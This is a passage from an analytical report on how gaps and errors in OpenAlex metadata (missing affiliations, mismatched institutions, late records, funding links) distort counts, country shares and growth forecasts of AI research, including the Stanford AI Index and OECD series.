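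Porter estimates that OpenAlex relies on affiliations taken from web pages for about 40% of its 2025 journal articles outside the medical index PubMed. He works for Digital Science, which owns a competing database, Dimensions, so he has a reason to emphasize this weakness. But his account fits the pattern Jahn found independently. It also suggests that AI is more exposed to this weakness than medicine, because PubMed covers relatively little computer science.

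The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* says, without giving a date for the figure, that affiliation information is available for only about 51% of AI publications in OpenAlex. This is lower than most of Jahn's figures, possibly because he looked only at recent articles in major publishers' journals, while the OECD's collection also includes conference and workshop papers.

The OECD warns that its statistics on collaboration may be too low as a result. A paper by an American and a Chinese author counts as a collaboration between the two countries only if the database has both affiliations. If each affiliation had an independent 51% chance of being recorded, both would appear on only 26% of such papers. If papers always lost all their affiliations together, both would appear on 51%, so the database would still count only about half of the collaborations, but their share among papers with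 affiliations would be correct.

### What OpenAlex has repaired

On 15 December 2025, Jahn looked up 500 of the Elsevier articles from 2025 that had no affiliation in the Walden snapshot. About a quarter of them had one by then. If the sample was typical, Elsevier's coverage for 2025 had risen from 6.3% to about 30%, still far below its earlier level.

OpenAlex made a bigger repair in early 2026. It found that 23.9 million affiliation lines were missing from one of its internal tables, and adding them restored institutions for about 20 million works. The loss was OpenAlex's own fault, since it already had the text. OpenAlex also applied about 165,000 corrections from Works-Magnet, a tool run by the French research ministry.

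Staff at member institutions can now correct some matches themselves, by connecting an affiliation line to their institution's ROR entry or removing a wrong connection. According to OpenAlex, they can't claim a paper whose affiliation line doesn't mention the institution. OpenAlex had received about 100,000 of these corrections by spring 2026. The tool was initially only for members, who pay at least $5,000 a year, so it will tend to raise the counts of universities with spare money and staff. So far its effect must be small compared with that of OpenAlex's central repair of 20 million works.

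The best evidence on the errors that remained after the repairs comes from a study of German institutions. Lovakov and Sterligov (2026), in *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications in top-tier journals*, used data from October 2026, after the latest change to the matching program. They began with 2,032 leading journals and kept the 639 for which OpenAlex and Scopus held nearly the same number of papers. Differences between the two databases in those journals should mostly reflect affiliations rather than coverage. They then counted the papers that 200 German institutions published from 2020 to 2025.

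OpenAlex had 6.8% fewer links between institutions and papers than Scopus, and 9.2% fewer for Elsevier's journals. If 94% of Elsevier's 2025 articles had still lacked an institution, that year alone would have lowered Elsevier's six-year total by about 15%. OpenAlex must therefore have recovered most of the missing institutions, at least in these journals. Across all publishers, the gap was 4.9% for 2020, 8.2% for 2024 and 6.6% for 2025. A German trend from OpenAlex would therefore still look slightly too weak, but much less so than in December 2025.

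Lovakov and Sterligov recommend repeating older analyses that used OpenAlex's affiliation data, because OpenAlex has since corrected many affiliations. They also warn that the rest of OpenAlex may not be as good, since they chose leading journals and well-known institutions. They left out the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, an important AI journal, because they required similar paper totals in both databases, and OpenAlex had only 91 of the journal's papers, compared with 2,022 in Scopus.

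### Rankings that hold and totals that don't

OpenAlex and Scopus rank German institutions by number of papers in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.993, where 1 would mean an identical order. An analyst who wants to know which German universities publish the most can use either database. Individual totals are much less reliable. OpenAlex listed 775 papers for the University of Lübeck, while Scopus listed 1,414. For the Max Planck Institute of Geoanthropology, OpenAlex listed none and Scopus listed 159.

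Thirty journals accounted for 61% of the missing links. *Physics Letters B* alone lacked 1,678, more than half of its total in Scopus. Many of the worst cases were in particle physics and astrophysics, where a paper can have a very large team from many institutions. Most AI papers have far fewer authors. For the Association for Computing Machinery, a major publisher of computing research, OpenAlex had slightly more links than Scopus, which suggests that OpenAlex's data on German computer scientists are better than the overall gap implies.

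To find out why Scopus and OpenAlex differ, Lovakov and Sterligov examined 67 institution-journal pairs with large differences. For these pairs, Scopus had 4,645 links between papers and institutions that OpenAlex lacked. In 23% of them, OpenAlex had no affiliation text for any of the paper's authors. In another 34%, it had the paper and apparently the right author, but not the affiliation that Scopus recorded. In only two cases, OpenAlex had the institution's name in an author's affiliation text but failed to assign the institution.

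Those two cases suggest that the matching program now does little harm to large, well-documented institutions. A better program couldn't restore most of the missing links, because the text it needs is absent or wrong. But another 16.5% of the links involved a department, a related organization or an ambiguous address, and the program may have missed some of those.

Other differences result from how each database defines an institution. Scopus could count papers from iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, towards a university's total, while OpenAlex treated the centre as a separate organization. But OpenAlex listed a physics research group under both the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Dresden, so a paper by a Dresden physicist could count for Würzburg even if nobody from Würzburg had worked on it.

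Confusing Würzburg with Dresden doesn't change Germany's total, because both are in Germany. Lovakov and Sterligov cite a 2026 study by Mitchell, Johnson and Porter, which found that affiliations in both OpenAlex and Scopus were more accurate for countries than for institutions. Some errors do change the country, however. One physics paper lists A. Lelek at the University of Antwerp, but OpenAlex placed Lelek at an institute in Minsk, so the paper could be counted for Belarus instead of Belgium. Scopus had the right university but added a German laboratory that the paper doesn't mention.

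### China's share in the AI Index

Missing affiliations had a large effect on the AI Index. The table compares the national shares for 2023 from the 2025 edition with those for 2024 from the 2026 edition. The last two columns leave out papers whose country is unknown and rescale the other shares to total 100%.

| | 2023, as published | 2024, as published | 2023, known countries only | 2024, known countries only |
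|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23.20% | 17.76% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| Europe | 15.22% | 11.05% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| India | 9.22% | 7.55% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| United States | 9.20% | 7.29% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| Rest of the world | 22.51% | 17.10% | 28.4% | 28.1% |
| Unknown | 20.65% | 39.25% | | |

The share of AI papers with no known country nearly doubled in a single year, which Stanford HAI says probably reflects changes in metadata coverage. As a result, the published share of every part of the world fell, and China's fell by almost a quarter. Among papers with a known country, China's share did not change, and the American share rose slightly.

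To rescale the shares, an analyst divides each one by the total for known countries. For China in 2024:

$$\frac{17.76}{100 - 39.25} = 29.2\%$$

Country shares calculated from just the papers with a known country are correct for all papers only if the data are missing at random, meaning that the papers without a country are divided among countries in the same proportions as the rest. If 29% of the papers with a known country came from China, 29% of the papers without one must have come from China too.

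Rescaling the counts to make up for missing affiliations may misstate each country's share, because the gaps are concentrated in certain publishers. Suppose country A publishes 600 AI papers and country B publishes 400, and one publisher handles 40% of A's papers but only 20% of B's. If that publisher's affiliations disappear, A is left with 360 papers and B with 320. Rescaling would then give A 53% of the total, when its real share is 60%. The effect on China and the United States depends on how much of each country's AI research appears with Elsevier and other publishers that withhold affiliations.

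Citations are another sign that the data are not missing at random. According to Stanford HAI, papers of unknown country made up 20.65% of AI publications in the 2025 edition but received only 7.54% of the citations. On average, a paper without a country therefore had less than a third as many citations as a paper with one. Some of these records could be minor items, or duplicates of papers whose citations are attached to another record. Others could be ordinary papers from places whose research attracts few citations. The figures don't show which countries are responsible.

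The papers behind the 2024 spike also seem to have few citations. From 2023 to 2024, the published shares of papers fell by 23% for China, 27% for Europe and 21% for the United States, but their shares of citations fell by only 9%, 7% and 3%. If the two sets of shares cover the same papers, a loss of typical Elsevier articles would probably have reduced the citation shares more. Preprints or other poorly documented records may explain much of the spike, in which case the evidence from Jahn's journal articles would apply to only part of it.

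### How far the true shares could be from the published ones

An analyst can calculate the widest possible range for each country without assuming anything about the papers whose country is unknown. The lowest value includes none of these papers, and the highest includes all of them. The ranges below treat each of these papers as belonging to one country.

| | Lowest and highest share, 2023 | Lowest and highest share, 2024 |
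|---|---|---|
| China | 23.2% to 43.9% | 17.8% to 57.0% |
| United States | 9.2% to 29.9% | 7.3% to 46.5% |

The ranges overlap in both years, so the data don't strictly prove that China published more AI papers than the United States. But the United States could be ahead only if the papers without an affiliation were very different from the rest. In 2024, China leads by 10.5 points, and 39.25% of the total is unknown. For the United States to catch up, its share of the unknown papers would have to be about 27 points higher than China's, for example 40% against 13%. Among the known papers, China is 17 points ahead. Neither the publisher pattern nor the citations suggest such a reversal, so we can safely conclude that China published more.

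It is unclear whether India has overtaken the United States in AI papers, because the gap between them is much smaller than the likely error. India led by 0.26 points in 2024, but the two would be tied if the United States' share of the papers with no known country were 0.7 points higher than India's. They were also almost tied in 2023, when much less data was missing.

China's trend is also uncertain, although its lead is not. If Chinese authors wrote 22% of the unknown papers from 2024, China's true share would be about 26%, a decline from the rescaled 29% for 2023. If they wrote 37%, it would be about 32%, an increase. Both are plausible, so the most reasonable conclusion is that the published fall is an artefact and any real change is too small to see in these data.

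The AI Index's text also states that the American share of publications fell by 3 percentage points, but the two editions show a decline from 9.20% to 7.29%, which is 1.9 points. Stanford HAI may have recalculated the 2023 figure as about 10.3% for the new edition. It may instead have subtracted the American 7.29% from North America's 2023 share, which was 10.31% in the earlier edition. Either way, the growth of the unknown category could account for the whole decline, because the American share of papers with a known country rose.

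### Did universities lose ground?

The AI Index also divides papers by type of institution. Academia's share fell from 84.9% for 2023 to 68.1% for 2024. Over the same period, government's share rose from 4.9% to 12.4% and industry's from 7.1% to 11.5%. If these changes were real, they would be among the biggest shifts in AI research in years.

The larger unknown category can explain at most part of the fall in academia's share. Both editions leave out papers with unknown affiliations, so the category could lower the share only if university papers were more likely to lose their affiliations. In 2023, 79.35% of the total had a known country, and academia's 84.9% of that is about 67.4 points. The known part then shrank by 18.6 points. Even if all 18.6 had come from universities, academia would have kept 48.8 of the remaining 60.75 points, or 80%, which leaves the other 12 points of the fall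 unexplained. This assumes that the national and sector figures cover roughly the same papers and that nothing else changed.

The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's report charts academia's share for every year from 2013 to 2024 on a vertical axis that ends at 70%. In the 2025 edition, that share was 85.9% in 2013 and 84.9% in 2023, too high to fit on the new chart. Stanford HAI therefore appears to have recalculated the earlier years too, with much lower results. In that case, most of the fall in academia's share comes from the recalculation and not from a change between 2023 and 2024.

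The regional figures also look more like a change in method than a change in who does the research.

| Academia's share of AI papers | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| China | 84.5% | 54.7% |
| Europe | 79.5% | 55.3% |
| United States | 75.6% | 50.9% |

In China, the government share rose from 7.0% in 2023 to 25.1% in 2024. Government institutes are unlikely to have more than tripled their share of Chinese AI research in a year. Outside China, Europe and the United States, academia's share seems to have barely changed. It was about 90% in 2023 and 89% in 2024, if the world averages are correct and each area is weighted by its share of papers with a known country.

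A new way of counting institutions could produce this pattern. A paper from a Chinese university might also list a state research institute, and crediting both would lower academia's share more than crediting only one. Adding credits for parent organizations, as in the count that linked Dresden's papers to Würzburg, could have a similar effect, and so could a change in which organizations the database labels as government. The published figures don't show which of these happened, if any.

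We can't tell from the two editions whether academia's share really fell in 2024. Most of the 17-point fall is almost certainly not a real one-year change, but a few points of it could be. Calculating both years with the same method, from the same snapshot, would answer the question.

### Papers matched to the wrong organization

Wrong matches are harder to notice than missing affiliations because the record looks complete. In July 2026, OpenAlex checked for wrong matches involving organizations on government security lists. Research funders use these lists to screen applicants for ties to foreign militaries or sanctioned bodies, and a wrong match can delay a grant or start an investigation.

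In *When affiliation errors become a research security problem*, OpenAlex describes how it matched lists from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia to ROR and identified 192 organizations, with about 4.24 million works between them. It then screened all roughly 2.5 million affiliation lines linked to those organizations for names that belonged to other organizations. It found 6,191 such lines, about one in 400, and submitted corrections to remove the links.

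Most of the published examples, like the Japanese engineering firm mentioned earlier, involve a small organization with no ROR entry. Engineering-Physics, Inc. was linked to Russia's Institute of Engineering Physics because their names share words. An American biotechnology firm was linked to a Russian institute with a nearly identical acronym.

One wrong line in 400 is far too few to change a comparison of China and the United States, even if every wrong line credited a foreign paper to a Chinese organization. But the figure is limited as an error rate because OpenAlex counted affiliation lines, and a single line can appear on one paper or on thousands. OpenAlex also checked only for confusion between similar names at 192 organizations, most of which are probably better documented than a typical start-up.

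A few wrong matches can make up a large part of a small company's record. OpenAlex linked papers from the University of Arizona's Optical Sciences Center, which has no ROR entry, to a company named Optical Sciences. The country could still be correct, but the university's papers would count as industry research. Many AI start-ups also have short names made of ordinary words, so paper counts for AI companies are more suspect than counts for countries.

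OpenAlex advises anyone screening researchers to read the original affiliation line before acting on a match. This can expose a false match but not a missing one. If an organization on a screening list has no ROR entry, OpenAlex can't match any papers to it, and its researchers will pass the check unnoticed.

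## Growth rates and forecasts built on paper counts

A count of AI papers can be a third too low and still give the right growth rate, provided it is a third too low every year. The observed count is the true count times recall divided by precision, so dividing one year's observed count by the previous year's gives

$$\text{measured growth factor} = \text{true growth factor} \times \frac{\text{new recall}}{\text{old recall}} \times \frac{\text{old precision}}{\text{new precision}}$$

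Suppose AI research grows by 20% in a year, from 100,000 papers to 120,000, while recall falls from 0.85 to 0.75 because a large publisher stops supplying abstracts. For simplicity, suppose also that every paper labelled as AI is about AI. The database then finds 85,000 papers in the first year and 90,000 in the second, so measured growth is 5.9%.

A forecaster who extends that 5.9% for five more years will expect the database to find about 120,000 papers. If true growth stays at 20% and recall stays at 0.75, it will find about 224,000. Recall fell only once, but extending the 5.9% rate amounts to assuming that recall falls by the same proportion every year, reaching 0.40 after five years.

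Better data can also distort growth rates. If precision rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and recall doesn't change, 20% growth looks like 6.7%. OpenAlex began removing non-scholarly records in 2026. In *Track deleted work ids in the snapshot*, Meyer (2026) announced a running list of the deleted works, which lets an analyst distinguish a cleanup from a real decline. Raw totals can also jump upward, as they did when the Walden rebuild added new kinds of records.

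A single change in recall distorts measured growth much less over a long period. Spread over 11 years, the fall from 0.85 to 0.75 lowers measured annual growth only from 20% to 18.6%. An average over a decade is therefore much more reliable than the latest year's figure, which usually makes the headline.

### Five editions of the AI Index

The AI Index has changed its data several times, so it is a good test of the formula. The last column of the table is calculated from the two totals beside it.

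| Edition | Data | Start of series | Latest year | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | CSET | 162,444 (2010) | 334,497 (2021) | 6.8% |
| 2023 | CSET, with Chinese-language papers added | about 200,000 (2010) | 496,010 (2021) | 8.6% |
| 2024 | CSET, with new sources and a new classifier | about 88,000 (2010) | 242,290 (2022) | 8.8% |
| 2025 | OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier | about 102,000 (2013) | 242,740 (2023) | 9.1% |
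| 2026 | OpenAlex and the CSO Classifier | about 102,000 (2013) | 257,890 (2024) | 8.8% |

The totals for AI publications in 2021 differ widely between editions of Stanford HAI's AI Index. The 2022 edition, whose totals Popular Science reported, counted 334,497. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counted 496,010, and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) implies about 240,000. Anyone who compared the headline figures across editions would think AI research had grown by almost half and then fallen sharply.

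Stanford HAI said in the 2024 edition that its numbers differed "slightly" from the previous year's, although the total had more than halved. CSET had dropped CNKI and the commercial database Dimensions, added OpenAlex and two other sources, and replaced its AI classifier. The main text still describes the count as covering papers in English and Chinese, but the appendix states that CSET used only English ones. Leaving out Chinese-language papers could by itself explain much of the fall.

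The growth rate hardly changed, however, because the new method cut the 2010 and 2021 totals by similar proportions, 56% and 52%. The last four editions all give average growth of about 9% a year, even though their totals differ by a factor of two. The editions don't cover identical periods, so the close agreement is partly luck, but a forecaster who needs only the long-run rate could use any of the four.

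The 2022 edition is the exception, probably because it counted 2021 too early. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the total for 2010 rose by about 23% and the total for 2021 rose by 48%. Records of 2010 papers can't have been late, so the 2010 increase must come from the change of method. If the new method raised both totals by the same proportion, late records added a further 20% to the 2021 total. This figure is rough, since Chinese-language papers may also have become more common. Stanford HAI did, however, end the 2023 edition at 2021 again because records arrive late.

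The errors do not cancel out for conference papers. In the 2023 edition, AI conference papers peaked in 2019 and fell 20.4% by 2021, to 85,094. The 2024 edition lists only 31,629 for 2021, but that is a 39% increase on the year before. CSET's old and new collections must have covered conferences very differently from year to year, and a reader can't tell from these two series whether AI conferences were growing or shrinking.

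Growth in a single year is also a poor basis for a forecast. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* gave the growth in AI journal papers as 34.5% from 2019 to 2020, up from 19.6% the year before. Projecting 34.5% for two more years would have given an 81% rise by 2022. The 2023 and 2024 editions reported growth of 14.8% and then 4.5%, or 20% over the two years. The data changed between the 2021 edition and these later ones, so it isn't clear how much of the 34.5% was real growth.

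### Did AI research slow down in 2024?

By Stanford HAI's count, AI papers grew by 19.7% in 2023 but only 6.3% in 2024. Late records are an obvious possible cause of the slowdown, because papers added to the database late are missing from the newest year but not from older ones. For growth in 2024 to match 2023, the true total would have to be about 290,000, with about 32,500 of those papers (11%) missing from the count.

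Two things count against this. Both editions left out the year that had just ended, so late records should have lowered both growth figures by about the same amount. And the 6.3% in Stanford HAI's 2026 edition implies a 2023 total of about 242,600, almost exactly what the 2025 edition had published. If many 2023 papers had arrived late, that total should have risen. (It would also have stayed the same if Stanford HAI simply reused the old figure, or if deletions happened to offset the new arrivals.)

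Haupka's counts of all journal articles in OpenAlex can be used to estimate roughly how much late records matter. In *Walden*, growth in journal articles from 2023 to 2024 is 6.7% in the September 2025 snapshot and 8.3% in the February 2026 snapshot. Applying the same correction to AI papers raises their growth from 6.3% to 7.9%. Treating all the 2024 articles added between the snapshots as late, and none of the 2023 ones, raises it to 9.7% instead. If AI papers are indexed about as promptly as journal articles in general, late records probably explain between about an eighth and a quarter of the slowdown.

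Some counts change far more than this. Han (2026), in *Questions on snapshot variance and ID drops*, found that OpenAlex listed 7,951 works from 2024 for the University of Arizona in November 2025 and 9,492 the following May, an increase of 19%. Another user, Christos Petrou, replied that leading publishers' journals are nearly complete after about two months, and that IEEE's take slightly longer. He suggested that the increase came from late books and other records, or from better matching of papers to institutions. If Petrou is right about the delays, a count of 2024 journal papers made in 2026 should be nearly complete. If a university used those two downloads to measure its own growth, most of the increase would reflect additions and corrections to OpenAlex's records.

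A drop in conference papers is a more likely explanation for the slowdown. The 2025 edition's percentages imply about 83,000 AI conference papers for 2023, while the 2026 edition reports 62,030 for 2024. If the number had stayed level, total growth in 2024 would have been about 15%. Stanford HAI suggests that papers may appear in repositories before the database assigns them to a conference. That would explain a shift from conferences to repositories, but not a lower total, because a preprint already counts as a publication. Stanford HAI also describes the conference share as declining steadily since 2013, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 34.3% to 23.8% in one year. It may have recalculated the 2023 split, in which case conferences explain less of the slowdown.

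Another check is to compare AI with computer science as a whole. AI's share of computer science papers was 41.8% for 2023 in the 2025 edition and 40.9% for 2024 in the 2026 edition, which implies that computer science grew by about 8.5% while AI grew by 6.3%. Late records should lower both growth figures. The drop in AI's share is odd because the same two editions show papers on generative AI rising from about 13,000 to 34,000 over that year. Missing abstracts could produce this pattern, because a paper without an abstract can still be labeled computer science but then fail the AI classifier for lack of text.

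The 19.7% could also be too high. An error in the 2023 total raises one year's growth and lowers the next year's, so the average over both years, about 13% a year, is the better figure to quote.

### The OECD's drop in 2024

The OECD's publication charts also show a drop in 2024. The OECD's *OpenAlex Methodological note* attributes this to changes in how OpenAlex processed its data and to outside factors, and describes these as mostly one-time shifts or temporary breaks. It lists six causes, including metadata errors, new data formats and problems with document types, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed. One of the six, author disambiguation, shouldn't affect the number of papers.

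The OECD does not list the cause that its own method makes most likely, the end of the concept tags it relies on, which OpenAlex replaced in 2024. If tagging stopped three-quarters of the way through a year, 20% growth would turn into a 10% decline:

$$1.20 \times 0.75 = 0.90$$

The dates don't quite fit, though. OpenAlex's documentation doesn't say what day tagging stopped. In *Upcoming metadata and schema changes*, Portenoy (2024) warned users in April 2024 that OpenAlex would soon remove concepts from authors, journals, publishers and institutions, but works were not on that list. The OECD's series also still contained AI papers from 2025 when researchers downloaded it late that year. Either OpenAlex kept tagging works well after 2024 or the OECD had another way of finding them. The end of tagging may have contributed to the drop, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Plotting the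 monthly percentage of works with at least one concept would take an afternoon and settle the question.

### The break of 2012

In *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, Hung (2025) used the OECD's series to compare countries over 25 years. Hung doesn't mention the 2024 drop, but treats the 2025 figures as provisional and warns that downloads made at different times can disagree. The study's main protection is that it uses each country's share of AI papers instead of its paper count.

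That protection fails if some countries lost a larger fraction of their papers than others. China's share rose from 29.6% in 2023 to 33.1% in 2024. Losing 15% of every other country's papers and none of China's would produce that entire increase. This is an extreme case, and China's share was already rising before 2024, so it probably did rise in 2024, even if the size of the increase is wrong.

A much older error distorts the study more. Hung tested for the year in which each country's trend changed most and found 2012 for China, the European Union and India. Hung notes that this coincides with the breakthrough in deep learning and China's growing national investment in AI, but stresses that the test can't show why a trend changed. But 2012 is also when OpenAlex began to lose its Chinese papers from CNKI, as Zheng and colleagues showed for science as a whole. In Hung's data, China's share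 of AI papers falls from 28.7% in 2010 to 17.0% in 2015 and then recovers, which looks very much like the same distortion.

The shared date is also weaker evidence than it seems. Shares add up to 100%, so when a database loses a large part of one country's papers, every other country's share goes up. The loss of a single Chinese source would therefore cause a break in three places at once.

The bump probably also changes the date on which China overtook the United States, which Hung puts between 2005 and 2006. Suppose CNKI supplied 60% of China's AI papers in 2010, the low end of its contribution to Chinese papers in general. Without those papers, China's share that year would be 13.8% and the American share 18.0%. Any CNKI contribution above 48% would still put China behind in 2010. The true figure for AI is unknown and could well be lower, but if it was anywhere near 60%, China took the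 lead about a decade later than the chart shows.

*Beyond openness* (2025) compared OpenAlex's coverage of 734 Chinese journals with that of Wanfang Data, a large Chinese database. OpenAlex's coverage peaked around 2010 and is much lower for recent years. Of the articles it does hold, it inherited more than 94% from Microsoft. Because recall for these journals has fallen over time, any long series that includes them will understate growth.

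Hung's finding that AI publishing has become more concentrated since the mid-2010s is safer because it rests mainly on China's rise after 2016, a period for which OpenAlex's data on China agree with those from Scopus and Web of Science.

### Predicting which ideas will meet

Some forecasters try to predict which subjects researchers will combine next, rather than how many papers they will write. *Forecasting the future of artificial intelligence with machine learning-based link prediction in an exponentially growing knowledge network* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2023) does this for AI, using about 64,000 concepts extracted from the titles and abstracts of more than 100,000 arXiv papers. Each concept is a point in a network, and a line joins two concepts once a paper mentions both. A program takes the network as it stood in a given year and estimates which unconnected pairs will be connected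 a few years later.

The best of the ten methods compared relied on a carefully chosen set of network features, such as how many other concepts each concept in a pair is already linked to. They beat programs that learned everything from the raw network. Gu and Krenn later extended the idea to more than 21 million papers, with data from OpenAlex, and used citations to predict which new combinations of concepts would have a high impact.

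A paper that mentions ten concepts can add up to 45 links to the network, and all of them can be lost if the database misses the paper. If the database has only the title, and the title mentions three of the concepts, just three links remain. The other 42 disappear unless other papers in the database contain them. If the database misses a quarter of all papers at random, a link found in only one paper has a 25% chance of being absent, but a link found in three papers has a chance of less than 2%. The errors therefore fall mostly on new and rare links, which are the ones forecasters want to predict.

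False links are harder to remove, because one bad record is enough to create a link and no number of correct records will delete it. Kim and colleagues found some records in which the stored abstract was really a website's navigation menu, and the software could connect every subject on such a menu. A paper on bacterial signalling misclassified as AI research would connect microbiology to machine learning. Requiring at least two or three papers for each link would remove most of these mistakes, but it would also make every real link appear later.

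The usual accuracy score does not reveal all of these errors. Researchers often report the probability that the program ranks a pair that became linked above a pair that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random errors make the program look slightly worse than it is. If a tenth of the links in the test data are random mistakes, a program with a true score of 0.90 gets 0.86. Systematic errors can leave the score high, because the same papers are missing from both the training and test data. The program then accurately predicts what the database will contain but may not predict what researchers will do.

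The arXiv network avoids much of this because authors supply their own abstracts. A network built from OpenAlex's subject tags would be far more exposed. It would stop gaining links when the tagging stopped if it used concepts, and if it used topics, it could show thousands of new connections in October 2026 that came from the new classifier. Researchers could measure how much this matters by deleting a tenth of the papers at random, then a tenth from a single publisher, and checking how many of the top predictions change each time.

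### How far forecasts of AI depend on paper counts

Most well-known forecasts of AI progress don't rely on paper counts, so even serious indexing errors would hardly affect them. They extend trends in the computing power used to train models, in benchmark scores, or in the length of the tasks that models can complete. Surveys of experts use publications only to select respondents. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at leading AI venues, and a few missing or duplicate names on such a list would hardly change the median answer.

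The AI Index takes its data on models from the research group Epoch AI, whose staff select notable models by hand. They estimate each model's training compute from the hardware used or the number of calculations, or from benchmark results if neither is known. Confusing two authors who share a name does not affect these data.

But hand-made lists also gain records late. In its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted 40 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones for 2024. The 2026 edition lists 50 and 30 for 2025, and reports that releases fell in all major areas from the year before. Both 2024 figures must have risen after publication, to more than 50 and more than 30. Comparing the two editions' headline numbers would show 25% growth in American models, whereas the updated list shows a decline. China's 2024 figure at least doubled, a far larger revision than late records caused in the count of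 AI papers. Trends in the largest training runs are probably less affected, because a curator is unlikely to overlook the biggest models.

Paper and author counts matter more in economic models of AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what happens if AI systems take over improving AI software. In their analysis, the outcome depends heavily on how many times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, progress speeds up if that number is above one and slows down if it is below one.

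Estimating that ratio requires the past growth rate of research effort, which an analyst without data on staff or spending might measure by counting authors. Suppose efficiency grew by 15% a year and the number of researchers by 20%. The ratio is then about 0.77 doublings of efficiency per doubling of researchers. If falling recall makes the number of researchers appear to grow by only 5.9% a year, the ratio rises to 2.4, and the forecast changes from slowing progress to an explosion. Merged author profiles also raise the ratio if they become more common as the field grows. Anyone who uses author counts this way should therefore try a range of growth rates.

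### Research that companies do not publish

Even a perfect index would hold only what researchers publish. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, and universities alone produced one. Yet Stanford HAI counted six industry papers among the 100 most cited of 2024, down from 19 in 2022. It counts papers that companies write with universities separately, so the six understates industry's role, but the decline is clear enough. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 edition, many industrial labs are publishing less often or disclosing fewer details. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models listed for 2025.

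Growing secrecy makes paper counts understate growth, just as falling recall does. If AI research grows by 50% while the share that gets published drops from 60% to 50%, the number of papers grows by only 25%. The effect also differs between countries. Hung suggests that the American share of AI papers may have fallen partly because researchers moved from universities to companies, whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex. If so, some of the decline reflects this move rather than a drop in the amount of research Americans do.

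Better metadata can't account for research that companies don't publish, because there is no record to correct. An analyst who wants to know how fast AI research is growing inside companies has to use other measures, such as research spending, staff numbers or computing power, and companies don't always disclose those either.

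## Linking papers to the money behind them

Authors usually name their funders in an acknowledgement or funding statement. The publisher can copy the funder's name, its registry number and the grant number into the metadata it sends to Crossref. Databases then match the name to a list of funders and, if possible, the number to a particular grant. The link fails if the author forgets the acknowledgement, the publisher leaves it out of the metadata, or the software doesn't recognize the name. Borrego and Urbano describe a record in which OpenAlex wrongly recorded institutions in the funding section as the author's affiliations, an error that could credit a paper to the funder's country.

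Until late 2025, OpenAlex took its funding data from Crossref. It then used a $3.6 million grant from the research charity Wellcome to start searching the full text of papers for funders' names. It extracted 27 million links this way in the last quarter of 2025. Anyone who compares a funder's output in snapshots from before and after that quarter will probably see growth that came from text mining.

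OpenAlex also imports grant records, which it calls awards, from funders' own databases. In February 2026, Demes's *Snapshot posted, new webinar* announced the first snapshot to include them. OpenAlex's *Awards* now lists about 16.7 million, and Harrison and Demes report that more than half are linked to at least one paper or other output. An award with no links may still have produced papers whose records don't name the grant. One of the largest sources of links is Europe PMC, a biomedical database, so grants for AI in medicine probably have fuller records than grants for machine learning itself.

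### How complete the records are

*Funding metadata in OpenAlex* (Kramer and de Jonge, 2026) tested the databases on 5,004 papers funded by the Dutch Research Council (NWO), so a complete database would list a funder for all of them. *Coverage and metadata availability of African publications in OpenAlex* (Alonso-Álvarez and van Eck) looked at articles in African journals from 1996 to 2022, many of which may have had no funder.

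| Papers with a funder recorded | Dutch-funded papers | Papers in African journals |
|---|---|---|
| Crossref | 67% | not tested |
| OpenAlex | 78% | 6% |
| Scopus | 78% | 16% |
| Web of Science | 83% | 33% |

OpenAlex's 78% dates from February 2026. Crossref's figure is from 2022, and the Scopus and Web of Science figures seem to come from the same study. OpenAlex has therefore caught up with where Scopus was in 2022, but Scopus may have improved since.

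The Dutch test also counts a paper as covered if the database lists any funder. In Crossref, 67% of the papers had some funding information, but only 53% correctly named NWO. If the same ratio held in OpenAlex, it would correctly name NWO on about 62% of the papers.

The African figures come from a 2023 snapshot, taken before the text mining began. OpenAlex listed a funder for 20% of the articles that were also in Scopus or Web of Science, but for only 1% of those found only in OpenAlex. Journals outside the paid databases may publish funded research less often, or their publishers may deposit less metadata. Publishers clearly differ in how much they deposit. In 2024, Culbert and colleagues found more than 4,100 journals whose articles had funding information in Scopus and Web of Science but not in OpenAlex.

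Records of individual grants vary even more in completeness. Kramer (2026), in *Open funding metadata*, compared 20 large funders in OpenAlex and OpenAIRE, another open database. Neither database linked more than a few articles to grants from four Swedish agencies, so a grant-by-grant analysis would make it seem that those grants had produced almost no articles. OpenAlex can link a paper to a funder without identifying the grant, which makes totals by funder more reliable than totals by grant.

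Funder rankings are hard to compare between databases because Scopus uses Crossref's funder registry and Web of Science has its own (*Funding Covid-19 research*, 2022).

All these tests check whether a link exists, not whether it is correct. Kramer left accuracy for later work, and in January 2026 OpenAlex still listed improving how it matches funder names as a task for the year. Nobody appears to have measured the completeness or accuracy of these links for AI papers specifically.

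### How one funder comes to look more productive

OpenAlex had mined the text of 78% of the Dutch papers that were free on publishers' websites, 7% of those free only in repositories, and none of the rest. This favours funders whose grant holders publish in open-access journals.

The table shows two funders that each spend $100 million and pay for 1,000 papers. For simplicity, it assumes that OpenAlex mines 78% of the papers free on publishers' sites and no others, always recognizes the funder in a mined text, and finds half of the remaining papers through Crossref.

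| | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers free on publishers' sites | 900 | 400 |
| Papers found by text mining | 702 | 312 |
| Further papers found through Crossref | 149 | 344 |
| Total found | 851 | 656 |
| Apparent cost per paper | $118,000 | $152,000 |

Both funders actually paid $100,000 per paper, but funder A looks 30% more productive per dollar because the papers were miscounted. Complete spending records would not correct this error.

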